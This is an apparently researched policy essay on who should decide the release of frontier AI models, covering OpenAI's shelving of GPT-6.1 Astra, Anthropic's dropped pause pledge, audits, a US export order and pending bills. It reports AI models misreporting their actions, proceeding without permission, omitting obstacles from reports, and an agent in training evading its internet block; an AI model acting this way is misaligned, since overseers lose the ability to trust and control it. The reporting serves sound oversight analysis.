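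For training, OpenAI is working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that OpenAI's guidelines name the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers. Mowshowitz would add the board and some technical staff, so that the power to refuse approval is not confined to one level of management.

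Directors can overrule executives at OpenAI, and in some cases at Anthropic. But these directors depend largely on evidence that their own companies' employees have collected, and neither company's policy gives an outsider a veto.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's internal process has stopped a release. On 28 September 2026, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, the company announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done.

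Jain told the Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It would continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools even when doing so might be unsafe. But it was less "lazy" when a task became difficult. Jain described this as a trade-off, since a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when it should stop.

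This is stronger evidence of a working safety process than the announcements of GPT-2 or Mythos Preview, because the faults OpenAI admitted to would not attract customers. For the same reason, OpenAI probably gave up less by shelving the model. Sam Altman treated it as a normal decision about a product that would not have been good for users, and OpenAI hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base.

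OpenAI disclosed what kinds of faults it had found and that they had worsened. Jain's published remarks did not include test scores or explain what standard the model had to meet. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* adds that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

The lack of a published standard mattered again in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, but outsiders cannot confirm that OpenAI held both to the same standard.

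### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, left the company less discretion. In it, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview.

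Its main reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic (2026) also gave three practical reasons:

- Its tests were often inconclusive. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended.
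- It had hoped that evidence of danger would lead governments to act, but they had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company. For example, it cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic now publishes safety goals, grades its own progress towards them, and issues a risk report every three to six months. It still promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. But these promises cover only models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

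The argument about competitors is serious, but every leading developer can make it, and if they all do, none of them will pause. The remaining promises also depend on Anthropic's own estimate of what its rivals are about to build.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the company had basically given up hard commitments and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. He still thought it more honest to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly later. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This answers the accusation of bad faith, but it also means that outsiders could never have relied on the promise if other developers held back,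 which is when they would most have needed it.

In August, OpenAI showed that a leading developer could pause briefly on its own. After its models broke into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra might reach the critical level for hacking, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that securing the company's research systems had caused "great cost and delays". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that its models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

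OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing the pause, so stopping briefly did not prevent it from competing. Anthropic was worried about a pause long enough to solve a hard safety problem, which could set a company back much further.

### Withheld from the public, in use at the company

A developer can keep using a model that it withholds from everyone else. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding, longer independent tasks and generating data. Anthropic called the model one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

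Using a model internally can give its developer an advantage nobody else has. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that staff using Mythos Preview were on average four times as productive. The paper also warns that a model used for AI research has unusual opportunities to do damage. If it pursued the wrong goals or someone tampered with it, it could distort safety research, put weaknesses into code or corrupt the training data of later models.

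OpenAI has already had trouble with models that the public could not use. In July, it disclosed that it had paused its staff's access to a model that was designed for long tasks and had disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that monitored use inside the company had revealed failures that earlier tests missed.

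On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around the block on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had written that staff should pause the activity behind its most serious alerts if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

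By November, some employees doubted that keeping models internal was enough. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release*, which summarises the Axios report, many employees believed that their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Sources also described tests in which the models had been difficult or at times impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK (2026).

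The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist. But Anthropic conceded the main point in its reply, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the company had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. Withholding a model protects people from misuse by customers but not from a model that escapes from a test, and it leaves fewer outsiders able to notice that something is wrong.

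### Audits and outside tests

Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each leading developer's safety case is adequate, but outsiders currently do much less than that.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors use confidential information to verify companies' safety claims. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally, its security and how its executives make decisions. Most outside assessments now rely on public information and products. A developer that shares more can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

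The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second relies less on the company's word and is a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth.

An auditor paid by the company it audits also has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to be lenient if it wants more work. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and rules to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. A separate body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. After a bad finding, the company's board and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases, but the public might see only a summary. The auditor could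 not stop a release unless a law gave it that power.

Anthropic has adopted a limited version of this. It commits to commissioning a roughly annual review of whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Apart from any review the trust requests, it must get an outside review of a risk report's substance only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment in public, so Anthropic could act before it hears their objections. In February, it said its models did not yet require such a review, but that it was running trials.

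Outside evaluators check only what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. They already test some models before release, but often in a hurry. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Many evaluators can only send requests and read the answers. With so little time and access, they may miss a dangerous ability, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

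The paper proposes three levels of access. At the highest, evaluators could examine the model's internal workings and train it further, as a determined abuser might with stolen weights. The paper also describes assessments lasting more than 20 working days, long enough to design tests for the particular model and repeat them.

Taxpayers fund the British institute, which makes it less dependent on the companies than a paid contractor would be. Developers still have to provide staff time and secure systems for testing. Testing has sometimes led to fixes. When British and American government testers found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, the companies used the results to strengthen them. But the developer decides whether a finding is serious enough to delay a release.

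### Disclosure and rules for access

Disclosure lets outsiders examine models they cannot use. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of less than a page on the company's internal use of the model.

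Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues propose more specific disclosures. Companies would report how much of the computing power they use to run models goes to internal models, how long these models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would also report who has access to the models and which uses they forbid. The public would see summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get the details, to limit the harm to a company's business and security.

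The developer would pay for this reporting. A worrying report would have no automatic consequence, but it would give regulators and the public something to act on. Disclosure can backfire, because a company may speed up its own internal research if it learns that a rival has moved much of its computing power to such work.

None of these checks helps applicants after a developer refuses them access. Anthropic and OpenAI publish criteria for vetted access, but they run and pay for the vetting themselves, and Anthropic also decides any second application.

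Toh and Jain want an independent body to sort AI systems into three tiers of access. It would consider a system's capability, how independently it acts, the field it serves, and its purpose and safety record. The body would assign each system to the highest tier that any of these factors indicated, so a developer could not get a powerful model into a more open tier by calling it educational. It would also audit the developer's evidence.

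That would make the general rules less dependent on the developer's interests, but individual refusals could still be unfair. An applicant would need written reasons citing a published criterion, and an appeal to someone who had not made the first decision. If a developer refused access to a security company that competes with one of its partners, it would have to show that the applicant was a danger, and a third party could compare the case with those of approved applicants. Appeals would take time, and detailed reasons might help a criminal write a better application, so the developer might have to share some of those reasons only with the reviewer.

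According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It would not count as independent under the test Newman and colleagues proposed if those companies provided nearly all its money. It would also need the power to publish a finding against one of its founders.

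## What happens when a government takes control of access?

US officials intervened twice in the spring of 2026 in Anthropic's decisions about who could use its models. In April they objected when the company wanted to admit more organisations to Mythos Preview, and in June they ordered it to stop serving foreigners. Unlike a company, a government answers to voters, but it can also want a model for itself, act on secret evidence, or treat one developer more harshly than another.

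### The April objection

In late April, Anthropic planned to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 in Project Glasswing. The White House told the company it opposed the plan. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, drawing on reports by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, gives two reasons: officials feared misuse, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, was among the agencies using it.

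The fear of misuse had some basis, because the press had just reported that outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. The worry about computing power was different, because an agency that wants a supplier to turn away other customers to keep its own service fast is acting as a customer, even if it has good reasons for needing the service.

Anthropic denied a shortage. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was talking to the government about bringing in more organisations. But the officials may have been right about the shortage, since a company looking for investors would not want to seem short of capacity, and Anthropic did cite a shortage when it launched Fable 5 in June.

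The press reports describe an objection officials raised with Anthropic, not a legal order. The objection delayed the expansion at most, since Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, twice as many as it had proposed in April.

Different parts of the government also wanted different things from Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. By April, the White House was looking for a way around that label so agencies could use Mythos. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives the agency that negotiates the contract a huge amount of power. She said other agencies then look for exceptions because they don't want to be bound by the first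 agency's failed negotiation.

### From a voluntary review to an order

In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examine their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had updated similar agreements from 2024. On the same day, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

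President Trump signed an executive order on the subject on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary process with three parts:

- A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this, using a classified test of hacking ability.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
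- The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14. The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Mussington thought Glasswing had left out these kinds of organisation.

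One clause says this part of the order can't be used to make a licence compulsory for releasing AI models. But another preserves each department's existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used some of those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own staff, use either model inside or outside the United States. The government acted because it had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards that it thought could expose dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

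Anthropic obeyed but objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), it wrote that officials had described only a narrow bypass that had led the model to find a few minor, already known flaws. It argued that no developer could prevent every bypass of this sort, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did not deny that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

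The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. For a few days, selected American organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody outside the company could use the safer Fable 5. The government had based the exemption on its trust in the users rather than on the safeguards.

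Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company did and promised before and after the controls ended:

- It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of flagging more harmless coding requests.
- For models that advance national-security abilities, it will give the government earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, with staff to help the testers.
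- It will quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let them test the repairs.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.

In a letter quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed "to proactively detect and address security risks". *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes complaints from some users that the model restored after the settlement refused basic biology questions and did less coding than before.

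### Was the order lawful, and could anyone contest it?

A company can refuse someone access under its own terms of service, but the Commerce Department needed authority from Congress, and it is doubtful that the department had it. The department cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets it impose interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it notify a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

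Until June, the department had never treated use of an AI model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that customers who use software on someone else's servers, without receiving the code, are not importing anything. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is also a strange basis for an order that covered a programmer in Canada. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

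Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the US government over the order on 23 June, arguing that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded the government's powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued* reports that Legion also argued that no export classification covers models hosted in the cloud. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge therefore decided whether the order was legal, and the department could issue a similar one again.

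Still, a customer could ask a court to cancel the order. If Anthropic or OpenAI rejects someone's application for vetted access, that person can apply again, but to the same company.

The government did worse on giving reasons. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the concern and that officials described the evidence only verbally. Avoiding publicity for a working bypass, if that was their aim, did not justify keeping the details from the developer who had to fix it. Anthropic later reviewed the report behind the order, by Amazon researchers, and found that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack in it.

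Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result. But if it is right, the order did not keep this ability from anyone, because people could get it from models the government had not restricted. Officials may not have known this on 12 June. The model had been public for three days, and they could reasonably have chosen to stop it first and investigate afterwards. A pause of less than three weeks is much easier to defend as an emergency measure than as a judgement that Fable 5 was too dangerous to sell.

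The government treated OpenAI more gently. At officials' request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step and released the models more widely in July. OpenAI could plan for the restriction and explain it to customers, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product on a Friday evening. Officials could not have handled the two cases identically, because Fable 5 was already public. But they imposed no similar restriction on GPT-5.5, which Anthropic found could do everything described in the Amazon report.

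There is little evidence that officials were retaliating against Anthropic, though its quarrel with the Pentagon makes the suspicion natural. The White House had been trying to repair relations since April, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. A published standard would have made the suspicion easier to test.

### Locked out abroad

The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. They conclude that for a country without its own leading AI developer, access to the best models is a privilege that the United States can withdraw within days.

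The immediate harm was probably small. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and older models still worked. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say the danger to allied security lies in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. That danger will grow if defenders come to rely on models that a foreign government can switch off.

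The restriction also damaged trust. Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world were now wary of AI services that a company could launch with fanfare and then pull from the global market. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in a letter on 3 August. The restriction was meant to keep American AI capabilities out of Chinese hands, but the senators warned that foreign customers may turn to Chinese open-weight models, which the US government cannot switch off.

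A more practical problem for international companies was that even an office in the United States can employ foreign nationals, and a company's software may send requests to a restricted model without any employee choosing to use it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to find every connection to a restricted model and prepare to block or redirect it.

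Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that other countries could protect themselves by negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, keeping open-weight models in reserve, pooling resources with neighbours, training more specialists and improving ordinary computer security. Legion's contract with Anthropic did not protect it from the June order, so a guarantee would have to come from the US government. An open-weight model on a domestic server would have kept running, though it would have been months behind the best American models in hacking ability. Almost no other country can train a leading model itself, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such systems.

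Foreign partners also waited longer for Mythos 5, the less restricted model. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 for Glasswing members abroad. The next version, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to American organisations in September. ITPro wrote that Anthropic had reportedly withheld it even from the UK AI Security Institute, which had never before been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. If so, an ally lost both the use of the model and its means of checking the model's dangers.

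### What the law requires now

The administration finished its voluntary review process by the August deadline but did not publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. The hacking tests themselves may need to stay secret, because developers could otherwise train models to pass them and attackers could learn what officials look for. Those risks don't explain why the public can't know how long a review takes, who makes the decision or how a developer can challenge it. Anthropic and OpenAI do better here, since they at least publish the rules they have written for themselves.

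In September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a further accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". A White House group called the SI Force has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Federal policy therefore still depends on developers' consent, although every developer now knows from the government's actions in June what it may do without that consent.

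Several states have passed binding rules. Tam, in *United States*, summarises three of them:

- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, makes similar demands.
- Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, to check that developers comply.

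California's and New York's AI laws target catastrophes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that both states count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. Both also classify a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls as a critical incident. Developers must disclose more under these laws, but do not need a state's permission to release a model or have to tell a rejected applicant why they withheld one.

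The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine developers that do not comply. The Act therefore gives the EU a statutory way to do something like what the Commerce Department did in June, and developers can read their duties beforehand. But it only helps the EU keep a dangerous model out of its market. It could not have made Anthropic or the US government give Europeans access to Fable 5.

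### Who could stop a release under the bills in Congress?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three broad proposals for regulating the most capable models, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would also leave stronger state laws in place.

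| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | Who could stop a release | Who would test the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Announced for introduction in the Senate on 3 December | The government, by refusing the approval that every advanced model would need | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
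| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July, then revised by one of its two sponsors | The government, but without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

Requiring approval and having a power to block differ mainly in what happens if the government does nothing. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a model would stay unreleased until it was approved, so a slow or understaffed regulator could hold it back without finding anything wrong. If the government instead had a power to block releases, a dangerous model could come out because nobody acted in time.

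A narrower bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler tries to avoid both problems. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The deadline protects developers from endless delay, but it also gives them a reason to submit models that are hard to review in 60 days.

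Another concern about licensing is that large companies might shape the rules so that only a few models are approved. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* questions for this reason whether governments should intervene in releases at all. Schiff thinks voluntary promises are a greater danger. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he argues that companies that put safety first risk falling behind if their competitors don't have to do the same. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

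The SAFE AI Act would cover models that a company withholds from the public, because government evaluators would test models before staff could use them as well as before release. That matters because the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown only of systems offered to outsiders. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that this bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, which is where the break-in began.

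The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to what the Commerce Department did in June. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, want "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They also promise due process. A future secretary could then halt a model like Fable 5 without stretching an export law or singling out foreigners. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. During that time, the government could stop models without yet having the published standards and trained evaluators to judge them well.

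The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three. As introduced, it would have replaced state safety rules with federal ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills would let anyone require a developer to release a model. A developer could still withhold a model the government considered safe, or give it to one bank and refuse another. The bills address the risk that companies release too much, and would do little for the hospitals, researchers and foreign governments that want access to a withheld model.

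Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a law of this general kind. On 30 November, he proposed independent safety tests and government power to block unsafe models, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that a slowdown was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

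Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but well short of the two thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry and resisted anything that might slow it down, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Unless he changes his mind or many Republicans join the Democrats, the government's strongest tool for stopping a release will remain the export law it used in June. No court has yet tested that use of the law.

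## What could give a developer the right to decide?

No law required OpenAI to publish GPT-2 or Anthropic to offer Mythos Preview to everyone. But a company can be legally free to do something and still lack legitimacy, the right to make a decision that affects other people. Philosophers developed most theories of legitimacy with governments in mind, and a developer needs a weaker right than a government does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes the liberty to issue and enforce rules from the power to impose a duty to obey them.

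A developer that keeps a model to itself needs only the liberty to refuse access. It would need the power to bind others if it expected rivals to hold back similar models because it had judged its own too dangerous. Choosing who gets a model first falls somewhere in between, because the developer orders nobody to do anything but everyone outside the chosen group has to accept the consequences. Defenders of the developer's right to decide can appeal to ownership, expertise, service, consent, necessity or public authorisation.

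### Ownership

The developer made the model, so it may withhold the model or choose who uses it, as any maker may with what it has made.

Most people accept this reasoning for ordinary products, and it works well when someone simply refuses to release their work. A novelist may choose not to publish a manuscript, no matter how many readers would enjoy it.

One doubt is whether the developer made the model alone. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, discusses the claim that developers enclose data when they train a model, as landowners once fenced off common land. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages that other people wrote. Those writers may deserve payment or a share of the profits, but their contribution does not settle who should decide about release, because they would disagree and some would want the model withheld.

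A more serious doubt is how far ownership extends when other people's safety depends on the thing owned. If a town's water is poisoned and one farmer owns the only clean well, his ownership hardly settles whether he may serve his friends first. A model that finds software flaws raises a further problem, because it gives its owner knowledge about other people's property. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, could help to repair or break into hospital systems that Anthropic does not own. Platformer quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's observation that a private company now had powerful ways to attack almost every well-known software project.

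Even so, the farmer can meet his duty to share the water without handing over the well. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs, which someone could also use to design poisons. A few approved researchers could run it in a controlled setting while everyone who needed the resulting medicines got them. A developer can likewise keep its model and still owe the public a fair share of the repairs. Ownership therefore supports withholding the model, but gives little support for letting the developer choose freely whom to protect first.

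### Expertise

The developer knows more than anyone else about what its model can do, so if whoever knows most should decide, the developer should.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund rejects the inference that whoever knows best should be in charge, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argued that if being right were enough, people would only need to work out whether Catholic doctrine was true to find out whether Catholics had a right to rule. And if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to work it out. A developer with a model that nobody else can run is in a similar position, since it would be certifying both the danger and its own right to deal with it.

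Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, including people who are mistaken about the matter itself. They may reasonably reject that claim if the experts might share a trait that distorts their judgement, even one that nobody has yet identified. At AI companies, one possible source of distortion is easy to identify, because employees who own shares gain or lose money from the decision.

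Caplan replied on Cato Unbound that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy is right. He has a point about technical questions, since a public vote on whether Mythos Preview can write a working exploit would be worthless. But a developer has no special expertise on whether a small water company should get help before a large bank.

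People who defer to experts also have to find the right ones. *Authority and Expertise* argues that obeying an expert makes up for a person's ignorance only if identifying the expert and following the advice is easier than judging the matter directly. In a diverse society, people will have reason to trust different experts, so no single expert gains authority over everyone. Security specialists disagreed in this way about Mythos Preview, with Fort arguing that much of its ability was already widely available.

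In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund wrote that some people do have a good answer to his question, "What makes you boss?", but that the answer has to include something besides their knowledge.

### Service

*The Problem of Authority*, by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, offers one possible answer, which he calls the service conception. An authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. People already have good reason to avoid cyberattacks. If a developer's restrictions help them do that better than their own decisions would, then on this view the developer has authority over them in this matter.

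*The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out two further conditions. First, getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself, which is why an authority on health has no right to choose someone's career. Second, the authority must base its instructions on the reasons that apply to the people it instructs. A developer would fail this second condition if it restricted a model to save computing power or please investors and called the restriction a safety measure, though the condition is hard to apply when motives are mixed.

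Under the service conception, a developer can also have authority over some people but not others. A small firm without security staff may well do better by accepting a developer's judgement about who should use a hacking model, but a skilled researcher who could safely use the model to repair her own software may do worse.

Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority meets the conditions. In a passage Kirby quotes, he writes that "to exist authorities must be knowable". Something is knowable in this sense if an inquiry suited to its importance would establish it. A developer that withholds a model may therefore need outside testing to have authority, even if it is right about the danger, because otherwise nobody else could find out that it was right. But Kirby shows that other parts of Raz's work imply that people's beliefs don't matter, and argues that Raz has to choose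 between the two positions.

The theory fits some people better than others. A customer can follow or break a developer's rules, and a rival can accept or ignore its call for restraint, but a patient whose hospital runs unrepaired software receives no instruction to follow. Raz's critics also say that he overlooks the special bond between rulers and the people they rule, which a company would lack because it has customers and shareholders but no citizens.

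### Consent

People who freely accept terms have to keep to them. A developer's users accept its terms, so the developer may decide what they do with the model and end their access if they break the terms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that agreements made to avoid something terrible can still bind people, as when soldiers promise to lay down their arms if the other side will not harm them. A company in Project Glasswing could therefore be bound by its agreement even if it objected that it had no real choice, since refusing would have left its software exposed.

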